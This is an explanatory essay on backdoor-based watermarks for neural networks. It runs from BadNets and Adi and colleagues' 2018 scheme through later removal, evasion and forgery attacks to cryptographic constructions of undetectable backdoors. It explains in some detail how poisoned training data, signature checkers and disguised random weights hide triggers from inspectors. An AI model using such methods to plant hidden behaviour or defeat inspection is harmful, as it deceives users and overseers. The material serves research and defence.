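# Yossi Adi's backdoor watermark and the two uses of neural network backdoors

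## 2017–2018: from a way to attack models to a way to prove ownership

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, while the model acts normally on all others. The input, or feature of an input, that sets it off is called the trigger. Researchers first studied backdoors as a form of attack, because someone who trains a model for others can hide a fault in it. In 2018 five computer scientists, with Yossi Adi as first author, proposed using backdoors to prove ownership. A company that plants a harmless backdoor in its own model can later prove where a suspicious copy came from by showing that the copy reacts to the secret trigger. Such a mark is called a watermark, by analogy with the ones in banknotes.

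A useful watermark and a dangerous backdoor have similar requirements. The model must work as well as before, outsiders must not find the trigger by chance, and the behaviour must survive further training. Results on watermarks are therefore relevant to the harder problem of whether anyone can find or remove a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

### How a network comes to hold odd examples

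An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. To train one, engineers collect labeled pictures, measure how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels (the loss), and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. They go through the whole collection many times, and each pass is called an epoch. They then check the classifier's accuracy on pictures they kept out of training. Training fits the weights to whatever labels the engineers supply, even if those labels make no sense.

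Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks can memorize arbitrary labels. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training, replaced every label with a random one, and trained ordinary networks on it. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random labels. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, roughly chance, because the random labels had no pattern that applied to them. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and on CIFAR-10 the networks could fit labels even when the pictures were replaced with pure noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, cites the experiment as evidence against the hope that natural data and the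 usual training method would together prevent such memorization.

When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, the networks learned the real pattern from the rest and memorized the false ones. A backdoor uses this spare capacity. If a network can memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels, a few hundred odd examples mixed in with the ordinary ones should take up very little of its capacity.

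### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into an attack in *BadNets*. Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. In the outsourced case, the user sends the trainer a network design and the training data, gets weights back, and accepts the model if its accuracy on pictures the trainer never sees reaches a target. A malicious trainer needs a model that passes this check but errs whenever the trigger is present. The trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, because the user has fixed the design, so the same weights must do both jobs. The trainer therefore poisons the training data by copying some of the pictures, adding the trigger to the copies and giving them a label of the trainer's choice, then trains the network on the mixture.

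A single bright pixel in the corner was enough to trigger the backdoor on handwritten digits. Across all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the pictures with the pixel.

A more realistic test used 8,612 pictures from an American traffic-sign dataset, in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. A detector trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs, and the three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, respectively. With the stickers in place, they misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and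 the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though a single photograph is weaker evidence than the averages. Because the backdoors changed overall accuracy so little, checking it gives the user no protection. Checking each class separately might have helped, since the bomb trigger lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful user could have noticed.

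Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored model of American signs on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. It scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a model without the backdoor, but only 61.6% when the sticker appeared. The backdoor therefore had persistence, meaning that it survived further training by someone who did not know the trigger. The test was easy to survive, though, because the user retrained only the last layers, and the neurons that responded to the sticker were in the earlier, convolutional layers. After retraining, the sticker also caused only a general loss of accuracy, whereas the original attack could make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

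### From attack to ownership mark

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), by Yossi Adi, Carsten Baum, Moustapha Cisse, Benny Pinkas and Joseph Keshet, built directly on BadNets. Cisse did the work at Facebook AI Research, and the others were at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where Keshet supervised Adi's doctorate. Adi, a researcher in speech and language processing, now leads a laboratory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

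Uchida, Nagai and colleagues had already proposed a watermark stored in a network's weights in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Reading it requires white-box access, which means access to the weights, and a thief who runs a stolen model as an online service is unlikely to provide that. A backdoor watermark needs only black-box access, because the owner can check it by sending the model pictures and looking at its answers.

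A team at IBM had much the same idea at the same time. VentureBeat reported three types of trigger in the IBM scheme: meaningful content added to training pictures, unrelated pictures, and noise. The watermark barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 78.41% with it and 78.6% without it, according to TNW's *IBM came up with a watermark for neural networks* (2018). Baum, Pinkas and colleagues describe the IBM work in their conference slides as the same technique with a different trigger set. IBM's patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), by Zhongshu Gu rather than the Gu of BadNets, covers the secret trigger, the wrong label and the query to a suspect service, but its claims contain no step that ties the owner to the secret in advance. Without such a step, a false claimant can pick out a model's existing mistakes afterwards and call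 them a watermark. The Bar-Ilan scheme prevents this with cryptography.

The watermarking scheme has three procedures. In KeyGen, the owner chooses a trigger set, a fixed list of inputs with a deliberately wrong label for each, and commits to every input and every label. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a value, the owner combines it with a random string and computes a short code from the two, for instance with a hash function. Others can learn nothing about the value from the code (the commitment is hiding), and the owner cannot later open it to a different value (it is binding). The owner keeps the trigger set and the random strings secret as the marking key and publishes the codes as the verification key.

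In Mark, the owner trains the model on the trigger set and the ordinary data together, either from the start or by continuing to train a finished model. This is the BadNets step with a different kind of trigger. The BadNets sticker works on any stop sign, so the network learns a rule, whereas Adi's trigger set is a list of unrelated pictures that the network has to memorise one by one.

In Verify the owner gives both keys to a judge, who makes three checks:

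1. Each label in the trigger set really is wrong for its picture.
2. Each commitment opens to the picture and label that the owner now shows.
3. The suspect model returns the committed label on all but a small fraction ε of the trigger set, where ε is the error rate that the scheme tolerates.

The first check matters because without it a claimant could commit to a hundred ordinary photographs with their correct labels, and every accurate model would pass.

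### What the scheme has to prevent

Adi and colleagues set out four security requirements, three of them as games that an attacker with limited computing time should almost never win.

Functionality-preserving means that the marked model is as accurate as an unmarked one. Non-trivial ownership means that an attacker who knows the whole method but has not seen the model must not be able to prepare keys that will pass Verify on it. Unforgeability means that an attacker who has the verification key but not the corresponding secret must not be able to convince a judge that the published commitments are the attacker's own.

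Unremovability is harder to define because two attacks always work. A thief can train a new model from scratch or replace the stolen model with an unrelated one. Baum (2018), in *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property*, calls these attacks useless because the first takes about as much work as making the original model and the second loses the stolen model's accuracy. The scheme is secure if only useless attacks succeed, even when the thief knows that the model has a watermark and how the owner made it.

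In the security game that defines non-trivial ownership, the attacker fixes the keys before the model exists, so the definition doesn't cover someone who already has the model and builds a trigger set to fit it. To defend against that person, Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the verification key on a time-stamped board such as a blockchain. They ask only that this happen before anyone runs Verify, but for the defence to work, the key would have to be published before a rival could get the model.

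### A secret that one showing uses up

Running Verify reveals the trigger set to the judge. A dishonest judge, or anyone the judge talks to, can then retrain the model to give other answers on those pictures, so the key is good for only one proof of ownership. This may be acceptable in a lawsuit with a trusted court, but not for repeated proofs to strangers. The simplest remedy is to plant several backdoors and reveal one at a time, but the model can hold only so many before it loses accuracy.

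The paper's appendix sketches a remedy without that limit. It uses a zero-knowledge argument, a protocol by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most of Verify converts easily into such a statement, except the first check, because somebody has to look at the pictures to see that the labels are wrong. So the owner prepares more pairs than necessary and opens about half of them, selected by a hash of the commitments so that the owner cannot control the choice. If the opened pairs all carry wrong labels, most of the sealed ones very probably do too. The owner puts only the sealed pairs into the model, then proves in zero knowledge that they open correctly and that the model gives the committed answers.

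The proof requires heavy computation, which Adi and colleagues acknowledge by leaving a practically efficient version as an open problem. Both parties must also turn the model into a circuit before the proof can start, so the verifier needs the weights and can no longer rely on the black-box access that made backdoors attractive as watermarks.

### What the theorem assumes

The central theorem is that, given a commitment scheme and a "strong" backdooring method, KeyGen, Mark and Verify together form a secure watermark that a trusted judge can check. A strong backdoor has two extra properties. Two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap, and the backdoor is persistent, meaning that removing it without the trigger set is no easier than training a model from scratch. Formally, if an algorithm without the trigger set can remove the backdoor from a marked model in time *t* and keep the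 model accurate, then the same algorithm, given any model, even a worthless one, must also return an accurate model in time *t*.

That definition makes the proof of unremovability short. The attacker sees the marked model and the sealed envelopes. Because the envelopes hide their contents, one can swap them one by one for envelopes holding unrelated pictures, and the attacker's success hardly changes. So the attacker must be removing the backdoor without knowing the trigger set. By persistence, the attacker could then produce an accurate model from any starting point in the same short time, which contradicts the assumption that accurate models take long to train.

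The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the network has a strong backdoor. Adi and colleagues do not prove this for any real network and trigger set. They support it with experiments on fine-tuning, rival watermarks and transfer to new tasks, but these cover only a few attacks, while the definition covers every algorithm that runs in time *t*. The theorem is still useful because it shows which assumption each part of the scheme depends on. Only the proof of unremovability uses persistence. If someone finds an efficient way to remove such backdoors, the owner will lose the watermark, but the protection against false claims will remain because it depends on the commitments and the difficulty of guessing labels.

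### The numbers

Adi and his co-authors chose 100 abstract images as the trigger set and gave each a random class. For example, they labelled one picture of coloured shapes "automobile". They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and added two trigger images to every batch of training pictures. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 over 60 epochs, each trigger image appeared about 600 times, ten times as often as an ordinary photograph. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models that learned the trigger set from the start of training.

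| Dataset | Test pictures, unmarked | Test pictures, marked | Trigger set, unmarked | Trigger set, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42 | 93.81 | 7.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01 | 73.67 | 1.0 | 100 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64 | 66.51 | 0.0 | 100 |

Watermarking causes no noticeable loss of accuracy. The marked CIFAR-10 model scores higher than the unmarked one, but the difference is probably noise, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. Unmarked models match the trigger labels about as often as expected by chance.

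A false claimant is very unlikely to succeed by luck with a set of 100 pictures. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, at least 90 of the claimant's 100 committed labels must match the model's answers. If each label matches with probability 1/10, the chance of this is about 6 × 10^-78. The 1/10 assumption favours the owner, because a real classifier may put most abstract pictures into a few classes, and a claimant who knew this would guess right more often. But even if each guess were right half the time, the chance of at least 90 matches would be about 1.5 × 10^-17.

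The same reasoning gives a minimum size for the trigger set. Write |T| for its size and |L| for the number of classes. A guesser expects a fraction 1/|L| of matches and needs 1 − ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, bounds the chance of that by

exp(−2|T|(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

To push this below 2^-n, where n sets the level of security, the owner needs

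|T| ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

For n = 128, a common standard in cryptography, with ε = 0.1 and |L| = 10, the result is 70 images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound here, and an exact calculation shows that 50 images would be enough. The paper instead prints the formula as n ln 2 divided by (1/|L| + ε − 1), which gives about −111 for the same values, an impossible number of images. The printed formula has the wrong sign and omits the square and the factor of 2. The error does not affect the experiments, since 100 images are more than enough.

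### The attacker's reading

Beat Buesser of IBM Research told Dark Reading that backdoor poisoning and watermarking are "two sides of the same technique", and that the user's goal determines which one it is (*Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*). The four requirements support his view, some more strongly than others.

Functionality-preserving means that the backdoor doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, which the owner can promise to customers and which lets the malicious trainer in BadNets pass the customer's accuracy check. Unremovability stops a thief from removing the watermark, and it would also stop a victim from removing a planted backdoor, whether by deliberate cleaning or by the routine fine-tuning that most users do anyway. Non-trivial ownership assures the owner that a stranger's key won't happen to match the model. An attacker would want the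 same property, because a backdoor triggered by someone else's random test pictures would soon be discovered. Unforgeability is the least relevant to attackers because it protects a public claim of ownership, which most of them don't want to make, although someone who sells access to a backdoor might care that buyers can't pose as the seller.

The list does not include secrecy. An attacker does not win any of the games merely by noticing that a model carries a mark, and the game for unremovability even assumes that the attacker knows it does. Adi and colleagues argue that using random pictures with random labels makes it extremely hard to recover the trigger set from the weights, but they report no experiment that tests this. Cryptographers began studying provably undetectable backdoors only in 2022.

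In practice, the trigger set stays hidden because there are so many possible inputs, including about 10^7398 images of the size used in CIFAR-10. The owner has the list of triggers and can check a suspect model by running a hundred queries and counting the matching answers. An inspector does not know what the trigger looks like, what it does, or whether there is one. According to Baum, a user can detect the watermark only by testing a very large number of inputs. This helps protect a watermark, but it also makes a malicious backdoor hard to find. An inspector who can read the weights may be able to search more efficiently. The 2018 work did not try this, and the slides by Baum and colleagues list defending against "hidden" distributions under future directions, with a question mark.

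## 2018–2026: attempts to remove, evade and forge the watermark

The 2018 scheme assumes that nobody can remove the trigger set from a real network with far fewer resources than training a new one would take. Adi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning marked models (training them further), as a thief or an ordinary customer might. They gave the attacker as many training pictures and epochs as the owner had used.

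### The authors' own tests

Adi and his coauthors tried four kinds of fine-tuning. Two changed only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and two changed every layer. In each pair, one version started from the existing last layer and the other replaced its weights with random ones. Models that had learned the trigger set from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy (the share of trigger images that still get their planted label) under all four. Models that learned it only after ordinary training did worse. On CIFAR-100, their trigger accuracy fell dramatically when fine-tuning changed every layer and started the last one from random weights.

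Adi and colleagues also tested what happens when a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model. They planted 100 new trigger images in a model that already had a watermark, training for as many epochs as the first owner had, and then fine-tuned it. The original watermark, planted from the start of training, survived, while the new one faded. This helps an owner whose thief adds a rival watermark, but it also suggests that a malicious backdoor planted from the start is harder to remove than one added later. An attacker in the outsourcing scenario of BadNets can plant this more durable kind because they control training from the beginning.

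Retraining a model for a new task damaged the watermark more. After 20 epochs of training on STL-10, another collection of photographs, a CIFAR-10 model still gave the planted label to 72% of its trigger images, and a CIFAR-100 model to 62%. An ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 did so for only 24%. The researchers had to restore the original output layer to measure this, because the new task had different classes. An owner would need the suspect model's weights to do the same.

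All three figures would fail a check that tolerates 10% errors. But if each label had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, the probability of at least 24 matches in 100 would be about 10^-49. Whether a watermark counts as "removed" therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and the attacks below don't all use the same one.

The tests also left out several attacks. Fine-tuning used the final learning rate of the original training, about a hundredth of the starting rate, so each step changed the weights very little. No test used a higher learning rate, trained a new model on the stolen model's answers, or altered queries before they reached the model.

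### Evading verification

A thief who runs the model as an online service can leave the watermark in place and interfere with the check for it. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) described two ways to do this.

One way to evade the watermark is to steal several models for the same task from different owners and return the majority answer. The models mostly agree on ordinary pictures, but only one owner's model has been trained to give the planted label for that owner's trigger image, so the others usually outvote it. An owner could confirm at most 34% of the watermark on average with three digit classifiers, and at most 25.5% with seven. All the models were more than 99% accurate on clean digits, so customers would not notice a difference.

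But each of these watermarks had only ten trigger images. With ten classes, three or more matches out of ten happen by chance about 7% of the time, so they are weak evidence. If an owner had 100 trigger images and the same 34% matched, the probability of this happening by chance would be below one in ten billion. Even if the models' bias toward certain classes doubled the chance of each match, the overall probability would be below one in a thousand. A judge could defeat much of this attack by using a larger trigger set and a lower threshold.

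The other method needs only one stolen model. The thief trains a small detector on the model's internal features to separate natural photographs from abstract images, and gives a random answer to any image the detector flags as abstract. Detectors built on five ImageNet models were 93% to 96% accurate. The method relies on Adi's trigger images being abstract pictures, which don't look like anything a customer would send. The detector probably flags some ordinary pictures too, and their senders would get random answers. Hitaj and Mancini did not measure this effect on customers.

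### Removing the mark

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack that removes the watermark without correct labels or knowledge of the trigger. The attacker sends the marked model 20,000 to 30,000 ordinary pictures, records its outputs, and trains a new network from random weights on the pictures and outputs. Because the queries include no trigger images, the new network has little opportunity to learn their labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on abstract trigger images fell from nearly 100% to 20%.

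Making the copy took 158 minutes, while training the marked model took 112. Shafieinejad and colleagues say that the attack refutes the persistence claim, but Adi's definition only rules out removal that is much faster than training. The attack shows that time is the wrong measure. The definition gives the attacker correct labels for free, although labelled data may be the most expensive part of the model and the main reason to steal it.

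Their white-box attack is faster. It starts from the stolen weights, applies a penalty that shrinks them until the watermark fades, then fine-tunes to recover accuracy. It matched the black-box copy's accuracy in 33 minutes. Getting within 0.9 percentage points of the original took 190 minutes, again longer than training. The experiment also helped the attacker by stopping the shrinking when trigger accuracy fell below a target, because a real thief can't measure trigger accuracy.

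A thief could get around that with a test for whether a mark is present. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained hundreds of small digit classifiers, some with marks and some without, and trained a second network to tell them apart from their first-layer weights and average activations. The second network classified all 33 held-out models correctly when the mark was text stamped on the pictures, and did equally well when it was a fixed noise pattern. They report no result for abstract images. The thief would have to know the marking method and be able to train many models for the same task.

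*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows the role of the learning rate most clearly. It compares a new method, WILD, with the earlier REFIT, which fine-tunes at a high learning rate while limiting changes to weights that matter for the main task. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, REFIT at its lowest rate left the unrelated-image mark completely intact. At five times that rate, trigger accuracy fell to 22% and ordinary accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The survival of Adi's mark under fine-tuning at a low learning rate therefore looks much less impressive.

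WILD covers random rectangles of the training pictures with noise and trains the network to produce similar internal features for the covered and uncovered versions. The idea is that most triggers hide part of a picture, so a network that ignores such patches should ignore the trigger too. It isn't obvious why this should work when the trigger is a whole unrelated image. Watermarks of that kind were usually the hardest to remove, but their trigger accuracy still fell to 14%.

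*Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combined fine-tuning with distortion of the input pictures. The thief resizes each incoming picture, smooths some rows and columns of pixels, then shifts and warps it. A short round of fine-tuning adapts the model to distorted pictures. The thief needs none of the original data and can fine-tune on unlabelled pictures from another collection.

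The table compares these attacks on marks made of unrelated images, using CIFAR-10. The set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Attack | Access | Pictures used | Accuracy lost (points) | Trigger accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafieinejad and colleagues, copying | Queries only | 20,000–30,000, unlabelled | up to 3.7 | 20% |
| REFIT, lowest rate | Weights | 10,000 from the training set | 1.8 | 100% |
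| REFIT, highest rate | Weights | 10,000 from the training set | 4.2 | 22% |
| WILD | Weights | 10,000 from the training set | 2.6 | 14% |
| Guo and colleagues | Weights and control of queries | 25,000 unlabelled, from CIFAR-100 | 5 | 8% |

With ten classes, about 10% is what chance would give, so the last two rows leave an owner with very little evidence.

As a defence, Guo and colleagues proposed planting distorted versions of the trigger images along with the originals. This raised trigger accuracy under their own distortion from 6% to 99%, but they did not test it against an attacker who knows about it.

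The broadest comparison, *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), tested eleven watermarking schemes, including Adi's, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against a large set of attacks drawn from a survey of 29 methods. The attacker had correct labels for at most a third of the data, and both attacker and owner could tune their settings. A scheme counted as robust only if the owner could find settings that withstood every attack, and none of the eleven met that standard. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did, while keeping the stolen model accurate. Several of the successful methods were existing techniques that nobody had tried on watermarks before, which suggests that earlier claims of robustness came mostly from testing too few attacks.

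### How small a change is enough?

Two years after the original paper, Adi and Keshet helped to measure how fragile their watermark was. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Adi and colleagues looked for the smallest weight change that makes a network stop giving a trigger image its assigned label. They used a small digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons and 100 trigger images, and changed only the 1,500 weights of the last layer.

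This restriction makes the problem tractable, because everything before the last layer stays fixed. For a single trigger image one can even work out the answer by hand. Write v₁, v₂, … for the activations that the image produces just before the last layer, which are never negative in this network. Write g for the gap between the score of the planted label and that of the runner-up. If no weight may change by more than δ, the best option is to raise every weight leading to the runner-up by δ and lower every weight leading to the planted label by δ. That closes the gap by 2δ(v₁ + v₂ + …), so the smallest change that works is

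δ = g / (2(v₁ + v₂ + …)).

Altering only the weight attached to the largest activation keeps the total change smallest. For many trigger images at once, Goldberger and colleagues used a linear-programming solver to find the smallest δ that satisfies all the conditions.

Removing one trigger image took a change of 0.30 to 0.38 per weight and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 97% to about 87%. Minimizing the total change instead left accuracy at 94% on average, but at 56% in the worst case. Removing all 100 required allowing changes of up to 2.18 per weight and reduced accuracy to 5%, worse than guessing. Goldberger and colleagues concluded that 100 trigger images were enough to protect this network.

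That seems too generous. With a 10% error tolerance, a thief needs to break only 11 of the 100 trigger images. The solver also minimized the change in weights, but a thief cares about accuracy, and the smallest change isn't necessarily the least harmful. In one run, a change aimed at five trigger images broke 80 of the 100 with no significant loss of accuracy. Finding that change required the trigger images, so the method is a way for owners to test their marks rather than a ready-made attack. Still, it shows that such a change can exist even when fine-tuning doesn't find it.

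*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) guarantees that no weight change below a certain size can remove the watermark. The method measures trigger accuracy across many copies of the model, each with random noise added to its weights. A small change to the model's weights barely alters this collection of noisy copies, which limits how far their trigger accuracy can fall. The limit holds for any change within a certain radius, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, however the thief finds it. The guarantee doesn't cover a thief who copies the model by training a new network from random weights, because the new network will normally end up far outside the radius. It also doesn't cover a thief who distorts the queries and leaves the weights alone.

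### Claiming someone else's model

In a forgery, the claimant lies about owning a model to accuse an innocent party of stealing it. Time-stamped commitments stop a claimant who collects a model's mistakes after it is published and presents them as a watermark.

A more careful forger can prepare the evidence in advance. An adversarial example is a picture with small alterations, often invisible, that make a classifier give a wrong label. Some of these examples transfer, which means they also cause errors in other models trained for the same task. The forger trains a model, computes adversarial examples against it, commits to them with their wrong labels, and waits for a competitor to release a similar model. If enough of the examples transfer, Verify accepts the claim, because the labels are wrong and the commitments are older than the competitor's model. Jian Liu and colleagues developed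 this attack in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, and it worked against models that others had trained independently.

The 2018 proof does not account for forgery with adversarial examples. It assumes that the model errs on the forger's recognizable pictures no more often than on average, and that it labels the unrecognizable ones at random. Both assumptions are reasonable for pictures chosen without regard to how models label them, but an adversarial example is a picture selected because models get it wrong.

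One remedy is to stop claimants from choosing their own trigger images and labels. In *ChainMarks* (2025), the owner generates the images by applying a hash function repeatedly to a secret key, and derives their labels from a digital signature. A forger can try many keys but can't shape an image to fool a classifier, because the hash function's output is unpredictable. ChainMarks also sets the threshold for a match according to how often the particular model gives each label, because real classifiers favour some classes. However, the trigger images look like noise, so a detector like Hitaj and Mancini's would probably spot them easily.

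### From watermarks to malicious backdoors

The removal results are encouraging for someone who has received a suspicious model. Copying a model through ordinary queries doesn't require knowing the trigger, so a customer can do it as easily as a thief. Shafieinejad and colleagues also found that it worked on triggers resembling those in BadNets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of stamped text to 8.1% and of a noise pattern to 3.4%. Copying takes computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat, and the customer has to be sure that none of the queries contains the trigger.

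A method that defeats Adi's memorized list of unrelated images can fail on a BadNets patch, and vice versa. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, compressing the incoming pictures with a defence called Shield cut trigger accuracy to 11% for unrelated images but left it at 100% for a patch. A plausible explanation is that the network recognizes a memorized picture only in nearly its original form, whereas it has seen the patch on many backgrounds and can still find it after some distortion. Fine-tuning tends to remove the patch more thoroughly. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 data, the versions of WILD that Liu and colleagues tested left trigger accuracy at 6% to 9% for a patch and 12% to 17% for unrelated images. Testing a defence only on Adi's watermark could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how well it handles patch triggers such as stickers on road signs.

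Defences designed for malicious backdoors show the same split. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that pushes pictures of every kind into one class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, the method treats that patch as the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Shafieinejad and colleagues point out that this works only for triggers confined to a fairly small area. Adi's images share no patch and have many different labels, so Neural Cleanse has no common trigger to reconstruct. Fine-pruning, which two of the BadNets authors helped to develop, does not depend on what the trigger looks like. It switches off neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the rest. It inspired Shafieinejad's white-box attack, which weakened the memorized list.

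Neural Network Laundering, a 2020 method aimed specifically at backdoor watermarks, combines the two ideas. As Lukas and colleagues describe it, the method reconstructs a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, then prunes the weights that respond to it. When the watermark is a list of unrelated images, the method can't reconstruct the real trigger, so it could work only by pruning weights that happen to serve both the reconstructed trigger and the watermark. Lukas and colleagues included all three methods in their comparison, and none removed every watermark.

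Removal also has to meet a higher standard when the backdoor is malicious. An owner whose trigger accuracy drops to 9% can probably no longer prove ownership, but an attacker whose sticker still works on 9% of signs can keep trying. The researchers could measure how much of the backdoor was left because they had planted the triggers themselves, which a customer who cleans a suspicious model without knowing the trigger can't do.

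## 2022–2026: what cryptography says about hiding and removing backdoors

Experiments on watermark removal cover only the watermarks and attacks that researchers thought to try. Cryptographers instead specify what an inspector can see and how much computing the inspector can do. They then prove that nobody within those limits can find the backdoor unless some well-studied mathematical problem is easier than experts believe.

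*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing minor details, a service it could sell to applicants. The paper cites Adi's 2018 watermark as a proposed good use of such trapdoors, and notes that others have since attacked the watermark. The firm's backdoor is more powerful than Adi's fixed list of triggers, because the key can turn any input into a trigger.

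They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature, a string of bits, from a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

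The malicious trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see a difference, and seeing existing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

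An inspector who can read the weights may well notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. The inspector could presumably remove it, but still couldn't work out an input that triggers the backdoor. Reconstructing a trigger can therefore be infeasible even when the backdoor is easy to detect and remove.

They also prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would therefore persist through fine-tuning by gradient descent. Adi and colleagues had only assumed persistence, but this proof doesn't cover other methods of changing the weights, and a customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Copying the model through ordinary queries, as Shafieinejad and colleagues did, should produce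 a copy without the backdoor, since ordinary queries don't contain valid signatures.

### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is much harder, and the 2022 paper does it only for simple networks. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer gives a single hidden layer random weights from a normal distribution and never adjusts them. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its weights, adds up the results and takes the cosine. Training sets only the output weights, which determine how much each cosine counts towards a yes or a no.

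The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. They look normal, except that they follow a regular pattern along one secret direction. Moving an input a small distance in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the classifier's answer.

An inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell these numbers from honestly generated ones. Earlier work had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative. It assumes that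 it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

A client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the backdoored model would still pass. To catch the backdoor, the client would also have to check where the random numbers came from. But this backdoor is easier to steal than the signature one. The same key is added to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to find the key and use it on any other input.

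The white-box theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) attributes this limit to the need to compare backdoored weights with a known random distribution of clean ones. Nobody has described that distribution for trained deep networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern classifiers that resisted the weight-based defences in its experiments, but for the same reason it offers no proof of full white-box undetectability. Program obfuscation, which scrambles code while preserving what it does, extends the theory to more networks but is still far too slow to use.

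In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show how to plant undetectable backdoors in some deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer picks a secret vector **z** of +1s and −1s, then draws the first-layer matrix **A** so that **Az** is almost zero. Because **A**(**x** + **z**) = **Ax** + **Az**, the network gives nearly the same output for **x** and **x** + **z**.

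A random matrix of this shape already has many such vectors, but finding one is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The trainer knows one in advance, and the matrix still looks almost the same as a random one. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can tell the two apart with an advantage of only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, the advantage is 0.1, which means guessing correctly about 55% of the time.

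This backdoor is also less flexible, because its holder can make two different inputs look alike to the network but can't choose an arbitrary output. But the holder's advantage over outsiders is provable. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that this isn't true of the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides.

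### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and credit it to Or Zamir.

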